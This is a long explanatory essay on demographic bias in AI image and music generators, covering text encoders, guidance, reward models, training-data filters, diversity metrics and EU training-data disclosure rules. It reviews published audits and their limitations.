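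Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, trained a small image generator from scratch to test whether skewed text embeddings alone can skew the output. They balanced the training pictures for "nurse", "philosopher" and "person", but supplied embeddings in which "nurse" lay closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". The generator drew mostly women as nurses, mostly men as philosophers and a roughly even split for "person". Since the pictures were balanced, the embeddings are the likely cause. This is the clearest evidence that a text encoder can skew the output, although a small generator tested on three words is very different from a commercial product.

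Kuchlous and colleagues also prove a version of the claim. They measure the difference between sets of pictures by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse" are close enough, the pictures generated from the two prompts differ by at most a small amount ε. If pictures of women and men also barely overlap, the pictures for "nurse" differ from those for "man nurse" by at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the distance from the "nurse" pictures is at most 0.1 to the "woman nurse" pictures and at least 0.8 to the "man nurse" pictures. However, they concede that "close enough" is an extremely strong requirement, so the theorem shows that the mechanism is possible but not that real encoders meet the condition.

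*LightFair* (2025) measured gender skew in Stable Diffusion across 500 pictures per occupation. The skew was stronger for occupations whose embeddings lay much nearer to one gender than to the other. It also grew as the embedding passed through the network that removes the noise, so the text encoder doesn't seem to be the only source.

Park and colleagues compared four generators that use a language model as the encoder with four that use older encoders, and found more demographic skew in the newer type at every level of prompt detail. The two groups also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect. Better evidence of that effect comes from the same researchers' experiment on a single system, where removing the encoder's standing instructions weakened gender associations.

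**Guidance and the number of steps.** Most generators can strengthen the influence of the prompt through *guidance*. At each denoising step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = s(prompt) + w × [s(prompt) − s(no prompt)].

Here *s* is the direction towards more probable pictures, and *w* is the strength of the guidance. With *w* = 1, guidance favours pictures roughly in proportion to the square of their probability under the prompt, divided by their probability without it. If the generator drew equal numbers of men and women without a prompt, the odds of drawing a man rather than a woman for "engineer" would be approximately squared, as in the toy example.

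Roos and colleagues tested guidance on pictures of handwritten digits, where they could set the exact skew in the data by giving each digit a usual background colour. Stronger guidance produced more of the usual colours. The same trained model could produce output less skewed than its data with weak guidance and few steps, or more skewed with strong guidance. Stronger guidance also increased the skew in the output of a model trained on faces, where most young people were women and most old people were men.

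Roos and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 6 to 250, using the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women's share fell from about 5% to just over 1% with the same model. Roos and colleagues didn't estimate the share of women among lawyers in the training data, so they don't say which of these settings amplify the skew in that data. An automatic quality score stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing, which suggests that some developers could use fewer steps with little loss of quality. Because the skew varies with the number of steps, others may be unable to reproduce an audit that doesn't report its settings.

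**Preference tuning.** The reward models that developers use for tuning have their own demographic biases. Abdel Magid and colleagues, whose noise experiment turned many non-White figures White, also scored matched sets of faces that differed mainly in race or gender. The reward models tended to score men higher for occupations that are mostly male in the United States, and women higher for mostly female ones. But men still scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women didn't score higher in mostly male ones. HPS and ImageReward ranked White faces highest even for unflattering words such as "dishonest", so linking White people with good qualities can't explain the preference.

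A skew in those scores might not carry over to a generator tuned on them. In *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), tuning a video generator raised or lowered the share of men it showed, depending on the reward model. The prompts named an ethnicity and an activity but no gender. Before tuning, about 90% of the people shown were men. Tuning with one version of the HPS reward model raised this to 96%, while a later version lowered it to 61% and a third reward model, PickScore, lowered it to 69%.

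Cai and colleagues trace the difference to the human choices the reward models learned from. People preferred pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities in the dataset behind the first HPS model, and pictures of women for 11 of 18 in PickScore's dataset. The PickScore result is weak, since a fair coin would land heads at least 11 times in 18 about a quarter of the time.

A further experiment supports the idea more firmly. The researchers built two reward models from pairs of pictures that showed the same activity and ethnicity but different genders. They marked the man as the winner in every pair for one model and the woman for the other. Tuning the video generator with the man-preferring model raised the share of men in its videos from 90% to 98%, while tuning with the woman-preferring model lowered it to 65%, which is still nearly two men for every woman.

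## Hateful material in training data and what filters remove

Counting the people in training data doesn't show how pictures and captions portray them, so some auditors have searched the data for abusive material. Others have examined the filters that developers use to remove it.

### What searches of LAION turned up

Shortly after LAION-400M came out, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) reported in *Multimodal datasets* that typing ordinary words into its public search page brought up images from pornographic websites, including scenes of rape. These words included adjectives such as "big" and "small", nationalities such as "Indian" and "Nigerian", and words for relatives such as "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother).

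The search page could have skewed the results, because it used CLIP to match pictures to words, and CLIP has its own biases. The researchers therefore took every entry whose caption contained "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Latina" or "nun", and checked whether the caption or web address also contained one of seven words, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot". This was true of 34.1% of the 34,516 "Desi" entries, 28.2% of the "Latina" entries and 16.4% of the "nun" entries.

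A third is a lot, even though the check was crude. "Hot" appears in many innocent captions, and also in "photo" and "hotel" if a program matches parts of words. The researchers also gave no rate for a comparison word such as "Italian" or "monk".

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the images in the whole dataset were unsafe, which is consistent with these results. The 11,782 "Desi" entries that failed the check are about 0.003% of 414 million, so a dataset can have a low overall rate of unsafe images and still represent a small group very badly. LAION's own safety label marked 79% of those entries as unlikely to be unsafe. Either the label missed many unsafe images or the word check flagged many harmless ones, and probably both.

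### The Hate Content Rate

In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a later collection of about 2 billion images with English captions. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. A text classifier called pysentimiento gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. A caption failed if any of its scores exceeded a threshold, usually 0.5:

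Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions that failed) / (captions checked).

The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. The increase of "nearly 12%" reported in the paper's summary is relative. The rate rose by 0.046 percentage points, from about 3.0 to 3.4 captions per thousand. The researchers calculated the 12% cautiously, by comparing the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger one. The measured rates differ by about 15%.

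The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. The researchers conclude that scale "exacerbates hateful content", but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. LAION had also relaxed its CLIP filter between the two datasets, accepting looser matches between picture and caption, and the researchers mention this as a possible cause.

The rate counts every caption the program flagged, and some of those may not be hateful. The flagged share is so small that if the program wrongly flagged just 2 in every 1,000 harmless captions, more than half of the flagged captions in either dataset would be mistakes. One caption with a hateful score of 0.90 was a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hateful and others merely partisan. Classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets flag tweets in African American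 English as abusive more often than other tweets, and Birhane and colleagues knew of no tests of pysentimiento on different varieties of English. Because the program checks only text, it would miss a racist cartoon with a bland caption.

### Why filtering the images left hateful captions

LAION gave each picture a safety score and recommended dropping those that scored 0.5 or higher. The classifier that produced the score looked only at the picture. Among the pictures this filter would drop from LAION-2B-en, 6.25% had captions that pysentimiento rated as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But the dropped pictures were a small part of the dataset, so these rates imply that about two thirds of the captions rated as probably hateful would remain.

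Birhane and colleagues found abusive captions about sexual violence against women under inoffensive photographs, and they recommend filtering text and images together.

LAION doesn't appear to have published a reply to either audit. In December 2023, it took down LAION-5B, the larger collection that includes LAION-2B-en. *Who's in and who's out?* recounts that this followed a separate investigation that found child sexual abuse material in the collection. LAION later released a revised version, Re-LAION. The open dataset *MONET* (2026) used Re-LAION as a starting point and excluded any image that at least one of three detectors flagged. This catches more unsafe images than any single detector would, but it also removes every image that any of them flags by mistake.

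Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent, sexual or hateful ones. They tested each version mostly with prompts designed to provoke unsafe output. Reducing the share of unsafe training images from 1.2% to zero lowered the share of unsafe output only from 20.6% to 16.6%. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe regardless of the training data.

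The experiment also suggests that the share of unsafe material in a dataset matters more than the number of unsafe items, at least for pictures, which supports using a rate to compare datasets. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Removing the unsafe images didn't lower the quality scores that Friedrich and colleagues calculated, but those scores don't measure which people are no longer represented in the data.

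### How a filter for sexual images removed women

OpenAI described in 2022 how it had filtered the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. For violent images and for sexual images, it started with a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep. It trained a classifier on these, then had people label pictures that the classifier was likely to get wrong. It set the cut-off to catch nearly all such images and accepted many false alarms, reasoning that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke none of OpenAI's rules.

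OpenAI's filters made "woman" appear 14% less often in the captions and "man" 6% less often, and a test generator trained on the filtered data drew almost only men for "a ceo". OpenAI suggested two causes for the imbalance. The web may show women in sexualised settings more often, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. Or the classifier may have judged similar pictures of women and men differently.

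How a filter defines "sexual" also affects what it removes. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined an imagined filter for sexually explicit images on social media. They worried that it would flag drag performers and transgender people regardless of context, and asked whose norms its definition reflected. The same question applies to filters for training data, although the participants were raising a concern rather than measuring an effect.

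OpenAI's remedy was to give the surviving pictures different weights in training. A picture with a weight of 2 influences the generator as much as two copies of it would. To set the weights, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the original data or the filtered data:

weight = P(original | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and a filter removes 14% of the women and 6% of the men.

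| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 500 | 500 |
| Left after filtering | 430 | 470 |
| Share before filtering | 50% | 50% |
| Share after filtering | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Weight (share before ÷ share after) | 1.047 | 0.957 |
| Pictures left × weight | 450 | 450 |

The weights in the table assume that the classifier is given the same number of pictures from each dataset and can only tell women from men. A classifier that had learned exactly which pictures the filter removes would give every surviving picture the same weight, so the skew would remain. OpenAI therefore chose a simple classifier that picked up only broad categories.

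After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. The generator's images also became much more similar to those from the version trained on unfiltered data, though OpenAI gave no figures for this.

In the small example, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men lowers women's share by only about two points, which seems far too little to explain the CEO result, where a male majority became almost all men. Perhaps the filters removed many more women from business pictures than from the data as a whole, or the generator amplified a small change. The caption counts may also be misleading, since captions often leave gender out.

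Reweighting restores the original mix, so any skew that existed before filtering comes back. It also can't replace what the filter removed. If the filter removes every picture of a breastfeeding mother, giving extra weight to other pictures of women won't teach the generator to draw one.

### Filters for quality

Developers also remove data that they consider poor, and these filters often remove much more than safety filters do. A common method uses CLIP to score how well each caption matches its picture, then drops the pairs with low scores. In a 2021 audit, Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. It gave 0.28 to a caption that called her an astronaut and 0.31 to one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. LAION-400M's cut-off of 0.3 would have kept only the second caption. The researchers wrote both captions themselves, so the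 example shows that such errors are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

*Who's in and who's out?* tested the method on 12.8 million captioned pictures from DataComp, a public benchmark for building datasets. The filter kept the 30% with the best scores. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words. Prejudice in CLIP is one possible reason. Another is that a person's sexuality usually isn't visible in a photograph, so a caption that mentions it may match the picture less well.

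The researchers also had an Amazon program label the gender and age of about 11,000 people who each appeared alone in a picture. Pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. Older women passed less often than older men, but among young people, men passed less often.

The researchers call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes more from groups that are already scarce. Their results for race don't fit that description well. Pictures labelled White made up two thirds of the total, yet they passed the filter less often than those labelled Latino or Black. Pictures labelled Asian passed least often.

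The scores also can't show that CLIP is responding to the people in the pictures. Some groups may appear more often on websites with carefully written captions, which would raise their pass rate under any filter that checks captions against pictures.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) studied a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. LAION used it to select images, and the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on the selection. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach the top-rated set, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The set had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 9 with "transgender" and none with "nonbinary". The program's predictions are based on ratings mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western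 AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues connect the result to the "male gaze" in Western art. Favouring images of women can therefore still be a problem, because the extra pictures may mostly show women whom these raters would find pretty.

### Word lists and other text filters

For text, the simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any document that contains a forbidden word. The developers of C4, a large collection of English web pages for training language models, used a list originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this filter. The filter removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

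The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 31% of the documents fell into mainly sexual groups, while others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample of these and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. The rest were the kind of material the filter was meant to catch.

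To study dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates which variety of English a text resembles. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The researchers recommend against using blocklists at all.

The blocklist doesn't account for most of the scarcity of African American English in C4, though. The dialect made up 0.07% of the finished collection, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. The rest must come from the web itself, C4's other filters or errors in the program that identified dialects, which was trained on tweets. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American English is also often underrepresented and misrepresented in newer open training data.

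*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compares seven text filters on the same web pages. It identifies about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and groups them by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed.

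| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter based on WebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. This is true of the blocklist and the toxicity classifier, but the quality filters remove far more mentions overall and remove mentions of men at a higher rate. At these rates, the blocklist would lower women's share of the mentions from 21.5% to about 21.2%, while the WebText filter would raise it to nearly 25%. An auditor who checked only the safety filter could therefore be wrong about whether women's share rose or fell overall. The sample also consists of people notable enough for a database,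 so it provides little evidence of how these filters treat everyone else.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), also covered transgender people. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates show which filter was responsible more than how often such sentences are removed overall.

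Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the filters' general error rate. The students' reasons show why a better classifier won't settle every case. The students wanted to remove some sentences about sex work because these treated women as commodities, and to keep others because removal would make sex workers less visible.

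Comparisons like these require the text from before and after filtering. Researchers could get both for C4, but developers now tend not to release their filtering code or results, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's review of 55 technical reports on language models. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, says only that the company used simple rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content".

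## What diversity of sources means and how it is measured

Developers often call their training data diverse without explaining in what way. In its September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI writes that its image models "were trained on diverse datasets". The card lists three kinds of source (the public internet, partner companies, and the people who use or train the models) but gives no figures for them. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code section 3111* mentions "a diverse set of data" and then describes variety in legal status, since some of the data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain.

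### What "diverse" can mean

A dataset can be diverse in the places, languages, periods, makers or kinds of publication it draws on, or in the people it shows. It may be diverse in one of these ways and narrow in another. Ten thousand photographs of Kenya add a country to a dataset, but if visitors took them all, they may show plenty of wildlife and hotels and hardly any offices or schools. A London studio could photograph people with family roots in a hundred countries, but all the pictures would come from one city. An archive of front pages from 40 countries would cover many places but contain only news.

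The Broad Twitter Corpus contains English posts from six countries: the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* that it leaves out places such as Botswana and Singapore, where people also write in English. The collection therefore reflects a Western view of the English-speaking world.

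Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as diverse. Only 52.9% came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data. Of 21 datasets sampled from the "real world", 13 lacked information on who captured the data, where, and when, so nobody could find out whether visitors rather than residents had taken all the photographs.

The researchers want dataset creators to treat diversity as social scientists treat other abstract qualities. Creators would define the kind of diversity they mean, choose something observable to represent it, and then test whether the finished dataset has it. What creators choose to observe changes what a claim of diversity means. Several datasets claim to cover diverse weather, for example, but one sorts weather into nine categories and another into three.

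A dataset creator can test the result by comparing it with similar datasets, applying an established measure of diversity, or repeating the collection to see whether the mix comes out the same. Nearly half of the creators (48.5%) instead reported how well a model performed after training on the data. This is weak evidence of diversity, because a model can also improve by learning a shortcut.

Zhao and colleagues applied their method to SA-1B, a set of 11 million photographs used to train programs that outline objects in images. Its creators defined geographic diversity by the country where each picture was taken and that country's income level. A program inferred the country from place names in the caption, which can fail when a name is ambiguous, like "Georgia". A third party supplied the pictures, and its instructions to the photographers aren't public. Although SA-1B is better documented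 than most datasets, it still has the visitor problem, because we can't judge whose view of each country the pictures give just by counting the countries.

This documentation takes time, as the researchers admit, and careful selection makes it harder to build very large datasets. Some creators hope that size alone will make their datasets diverse. The paper on JHU-Crowd, a dataset of crowd images, argued that having so many images "results in increased diversity", but more images from the same few sources may not add diversity.

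### Counting sources fairly

The simplest measure is the number of countries, but it counts a country with one picture the same as a country with a million. An *effective number* corrects for this. It is the number of equally represented countries that would give the same diversity as the actual mix, and there are several ways to calculate it.

Suppose that half the items in a dataset come from one country and 1% come from each of 50 others. If *p* is a country's share, the version based on entropy is

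H = −Σ p ln p, effective number = e^H.

The large country contributes 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347 to H. Each small one contributes 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046, and together they contribute 2.303. The total is 2.649, and e^2.649 is about 14. (On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy is 2.649 / ln 51 = 0.67.)

The other common version is the inverse Simpson index:

effective number = 1 / Σ p².

Here the large country contributes 0.25 to the sum and the 50 small ones contribute 0.005 in total, so the result is 1 / 0.255, or about 4.

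The sum Σ p² is the chance that two items drawn at random come from the same country. The large country accounts for nearly all of that chance, so the small ones barely affect the index. Entropy gives much more weight to rare countries, which supply 87% of H in this example. The difference grows if the other half of the dataset comes from even more places:

| Dataset | Countries | Effective number (entropy) | Effective number (inverse Simpson) |
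|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter from each of 4 countries | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Half from one country, 1% from each of 50 | 51 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| Half from one country, the rest evenly from 150 | 151 | 24.5 | 4.0 |

If one country supplies half the items, the inverse Simpson index cannot exceed 4. This index suits an auditor worried about dominance, while entropy is better for checking whether a dataset includes many small sources. A developer who reported only entropy could make a lopsided dataset look diverse, so it is best to publish each country's share and let readers calculate either measure.

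Both measures ignore how different the countries are, so Norway, Sweden and Denmark count for as much as Norway, Nigeria and Nepal. The Vendi Score, which Zhao and colleagues mention, accounts for similarity by comparing the embeddings of individual items. It is also an effective number, but it counts near-copies as roughly one item. The score depends on which model computes the embeddings, so Zhao and colleagues recommend trying several models. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) cites work showing that existing diversity measures can fail even in simple cases.

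### Where the music in research datasets comes from

Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024), in *Missing Melodies*, went through 152 papers that introduced music datasets and recorded the regions and genres they covered. The hours they could assign to a region were distributed as follows:

| Region of the music | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6,128 | 53.4% |
| East Asia | 2,818 | 24.5% |
| America (without Latin America) | 922 | 8.0% |
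| South Asia | 589 | 5.1% |
| Middle East | 570 | 5.0% |
| Latin America | 333 | 2.9% |
| Central Asia | 57 | 0.5% |
| Oceania | 42 | 0.4% |
| Africa | 28 | 0.2% |

The effective number of regions, out of nine, is 3.8 by entropy and 2.8 by the inverse Simpson index. Europe has about 360 times as many hours per inhabitant as Africa.

Mehta and colleagues report that 86% of the music comes from the Global North, a group in which they include East Asia. Without East Asia, the figure would be 61%. They describe the 86% as a share of all the hours they examined, about 1.1 million in their table of genres, but the hours in their table of regions add up to only about 11,500, or 1% of that. If the other 99% has a different mix, the real share could be much higher or lower. The gap between Europe and Africa is so large that it would probably remain, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

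European music's lead in the datasets has little to do with what people listen to. The 50 most-viewed American songs had 149 billion YouTube views, against 2.4 billion for the European ones, yet the datasets contain more than six times as many hours of European music as American music. Mehta and colleagues point out that researchers often use European classical music, much of which is free of copyright. This preference for one period and genre therefore skews the datasets towards Europe, and a developer who looked only at where the music came from would miss the reason.

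The study also shows that a dataset can grow without becoming more diverse. MusicBench was made by expanding an earlier dataset from about 5,000 clips to 37,000 with altered versions of its clips, but the mix of genres stayed just as lopsided.

Automatic measures of musical variety may work poorly for instruments that are rare in the underlying model's training data. Fewer than 3% of the training clips for two widely used audio embedding models contained a sitar, tabla, accordion or bagpipes. Such a model might place very different sitar recordings close together, and a Vendi Score based on it would then understate the variety in a collection of them.

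### A photo collection made with consent

Sony AI took a much more careful approach with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, it has more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. Participants received detailed information about the project and its risks before they consented. They were also paid, which is rare for people whose pictures end up in datasets.

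The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists diversity in people's demographic traits, cameras, lighting and distance from the camera. FHIBE's creators collected this information deliberately, so an auditor doesn't need to guess it from captions.

The main drawback of this care was the time it took. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) describes a dataset "three years in the making", and Nature Asia's *人工知能:より公平な人間画像データセットを目指して* (2025), a summary in Japanese, calls the work difficult and costly. At that rate, Sony's team would need nearly a million years to collect the 3 billion pictures used for MOSS-Image, a gap that a company couldn't close by hiring more people.

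Sony AI built FHIBE to test programs that analyse pictures of people, not to replace web data. For testing, 10,000 well-documented images can be more useful than a billion scraped ones. But FHIBE is still small for some purposes. An even spread would give each of the 81 places only about 24 people, too few to say much about how a program treats people from any one place.

### What developers have to disclose

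The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, a rule the EU began to enforce in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), one purpose of the rule is to help companies that build on a model "to assess the diversity of the data" so that they can prevent discrimination.

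The template asks for less than that aim would require:

- **Size:** developers choose one of three broad ranges. For images, the top range is anything over 1 billion.
- **Public datasets:** they name each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- **Web pages:** they describe the content they collected, including its geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics. They also list the top 10% of website domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies.
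- **Licensed data:** they state whether they have any and whether it is text, images, audio or video.
- **Regional or demographic traits of the whole collection:** they describe these only where the information is relevant, practicable to provide and "readily available".

The Commission doesn't require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, because it wants to protect trade secrets. Even a completed template would therefore not give each source's share of the data, which is needed to calculate an effective number of sources.

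Source diversity is documented least for licensed stock archives. In its July 2026 summary, Getty Images (2026) reports that its generator's training data contains 479 million images, all licensed from Getty and other partners. It promises "diverse representation across cultures, ethnicities, ages, genders, and geographical locations" but gives no breakdown. A stock agency should know more about its pictures than a company that crawls the web, since it deals with the photographers and often has signed releases from the people shown. However, a stock archive is still a single kind of source. Photographers take stock pictures to sell, so even an archive that covers every country may mostly show what advertisers and editors want to buy.

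Microsoft discloses more, and its account shows that diversity of language, geography and source can differ within one dataset. According to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026), the image generator's text data is all in English. The company claims a "broad geographic range" for the pictures because many came from websites with country codes such as .jp, .de and .br. The codes it lists belong to ten countries, none of them in Africa, South Asia or the Middle East. A country code also shows where a website is registered, which may not be where the picture was taken, so the number of places represented is unknown. Microsoft acknowledges that a handful of large social platforms and hosts dominate the collection.

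Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its generator Muse Image offers only "Multiple languages and geographies, including EU official languages". Meta answers "N/A" where the template asks for other characteristics, and it refers readers to a page about its web crawlers instead of listing domains.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) could find only five public summaries of training content in January 2026, and none came from the best-known companies they checked first. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* website listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need one but for which the lab could find none. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and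 Midjourney's image and video models received a D and a D+.

These grades measure how well a company filled in the template, not how diverse its data is. Blankvoort and colleagues gave Bria, whose image generator uses only licensed pictures, a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness, and note that the template requires relatively little from such a company. A company can therefore earn a high grade while telling the public almost nothing about who or what the pictures in its data show.

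Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that more detailed lists of contents wouldn't be enough either, because they don't explain why a developer chose those contents. Web crawlers, for instance, can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites, and companies don't disclose how theirs decide which pages to collect. The criticism is fair, but disclosing basic shares, such as the percentage of pages in English, would still be a big improvement. Without that figure, it is hard to challenge a decision to collect mostly English pages.

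### Whether wider sources reduce stereotypes

The evidence that training a generator on wider sources reduces stereotypes is mostly indirect. Girrbach and colleagues found that what a word appears with in the training data predicts much of the gender skew in the output, so changing the data should change the pictures. But new sources help only if they show something different. If most nurses are women in the pictures from each of the 51 countries in the earlier example, giving every country an equal share will barely reduce the proportion of nurses who are women.

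Mehta and colleagues offer the most direct examples of narrow data and poor output. They report that a generator asked for an Indian raga may produce what sounds like a Western pop melody played on a sitar, and that the music service Suno can round the fine pitch steps of Arabic music to the nearest Western note. They published recordings, but they didn't have listeners rate a systematic sample or compare generators trained on different mixes of data.

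More recordings might not fix such errors, because a system can't learn musical details that its format can't represent. About half of the papers they surveyed (51%) generate music as symbols, much like a written score. The researchers consider this format inadequate for many traditions because it fails to capture details like fine pitch steps and ornaments.

English-only filtering causes a similar problem for pictures. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 wedding photographs online. Of these, 900 have captions in the local language, and 20% of them show traditional dress. The other 100 have English captions, often written for foreigners, and 80% of them show traditional dress. A filter that keeps only English captions removes 90% of the photographs and makes the collection more stereotyped, because the share showing traditional dress rises from 26% to 80%.

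Keeping the other 900 photographs wouldn't necessarily help someone who writes a prompt in English, because the generator may connect them mainly with the local word for "wedding". Similarly, when a prompt didn't state an engineer's gender, Stable Diffusion generated engineers who resembled those in training images whose captions didn't state it either. Machine-written English captions could connect the photographs with the English word, provided the captioning program recognised the scene as a wedding. Microsoft used many machine-written captions for MAI-Image-2.6.

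A generator can also lose variety that its data contains. If generation squares the odds, as in the toy example about engineers, the largest source will dominate the output for prompts that name no country. In the 51-country dataset, the largest country's share would rise from 50% to 98% (0.25 / 0.255), and the effective number by entropy would fall from 14 to about 1.2. Users who didn't name one of the 50 added countries would miss most of the benefit of adding them.

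A direct test would resemble OpenAI's experiment with its filter for violent and sexual images. A developer would train one copy of a generator on captions in all languages and another on an equally large set with only English captions, then give both the same prompts in several languages. The summaries from Microsoft, Meta and Getty Images contain no such comparison.

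## Assigning gender, race and skin tone to generated people

To compare two image generators, an auditor has to count the people in their pictures by gender, race and skin tone. Sony AI could ask the people it photographed for FHIBE about themselves, but generated people have no gender identity, ancestry or actual skin, so every count depends on labels that a viewer or a program assigns from appearance alone.

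### Legitimate labels and valid labels

Many scholars argue that it is wrong to predict gender automatically, but many fairness researchers routinely do it. Dong and Wang think both sides have a point, because "wrong" can mean either illegitimate or invalid. A prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, in which case it should not override what they say about themselves. A prediction is valid if it measures what the researcher wants to know.

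Suppose a researcher is studying whether recruiters treat women who apply online worse than men. Recruiters react to how applicants look, so guessing gender from online photos can give a valid measurement, although the guessing is illegitimate. In a study of the wage gap, the same guesses would be both illegitimate and invalid, because that study depends on workers' own gender identity. Self-reports are legitimate in both studies but may be invalid in the first, since they don't show how a recruiter saw the applicant.

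Dong and Wang argue that predicting gender is always illegitimate to some degree. A wrong guess insults the person directly. Even a correct one assumes that gender can be read from a face or a name, which undermines people's authority to say what gender they are. The program also has to rely on norms, such as long hair for women, and on a fixed list of categories, and its use reinforces both. They would still accept a prediction that helps fight discrimination when no other reasonable method would work, provided that researchers claim as little as possible about individuals and report only totals.

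Generated pictures are an easier case because there is nobody to misgender, and a generated person has no gender beyond the one viewers perceive. A count of apparent women can therefore be valid. Dong and Wang still consider such a count somewhat illegitimate because it makes assigning gender by appearance seem normal. This is the weakest part of their argument, since a label on a fictional doctor restricts nobody's choices unless someone later uses the same program on real people.

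Some critics would reject even this limited permission. Dong and Wang quote the researcher Os Keyes, who calls a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms". Auditors who study discrimination against women might object instead that the word "illegitimate" helps people who want no audits at all. Something similar happened when the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race to detect discrimination in car loans, and corporations and political opponents attacked the estimates as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang reply that rejecting all such estimates would leave real discrimination undetected. I find this convincing for generated pictures, because without gender labels nobody could report that a generator had drawn 10,000 firefighters and no women.

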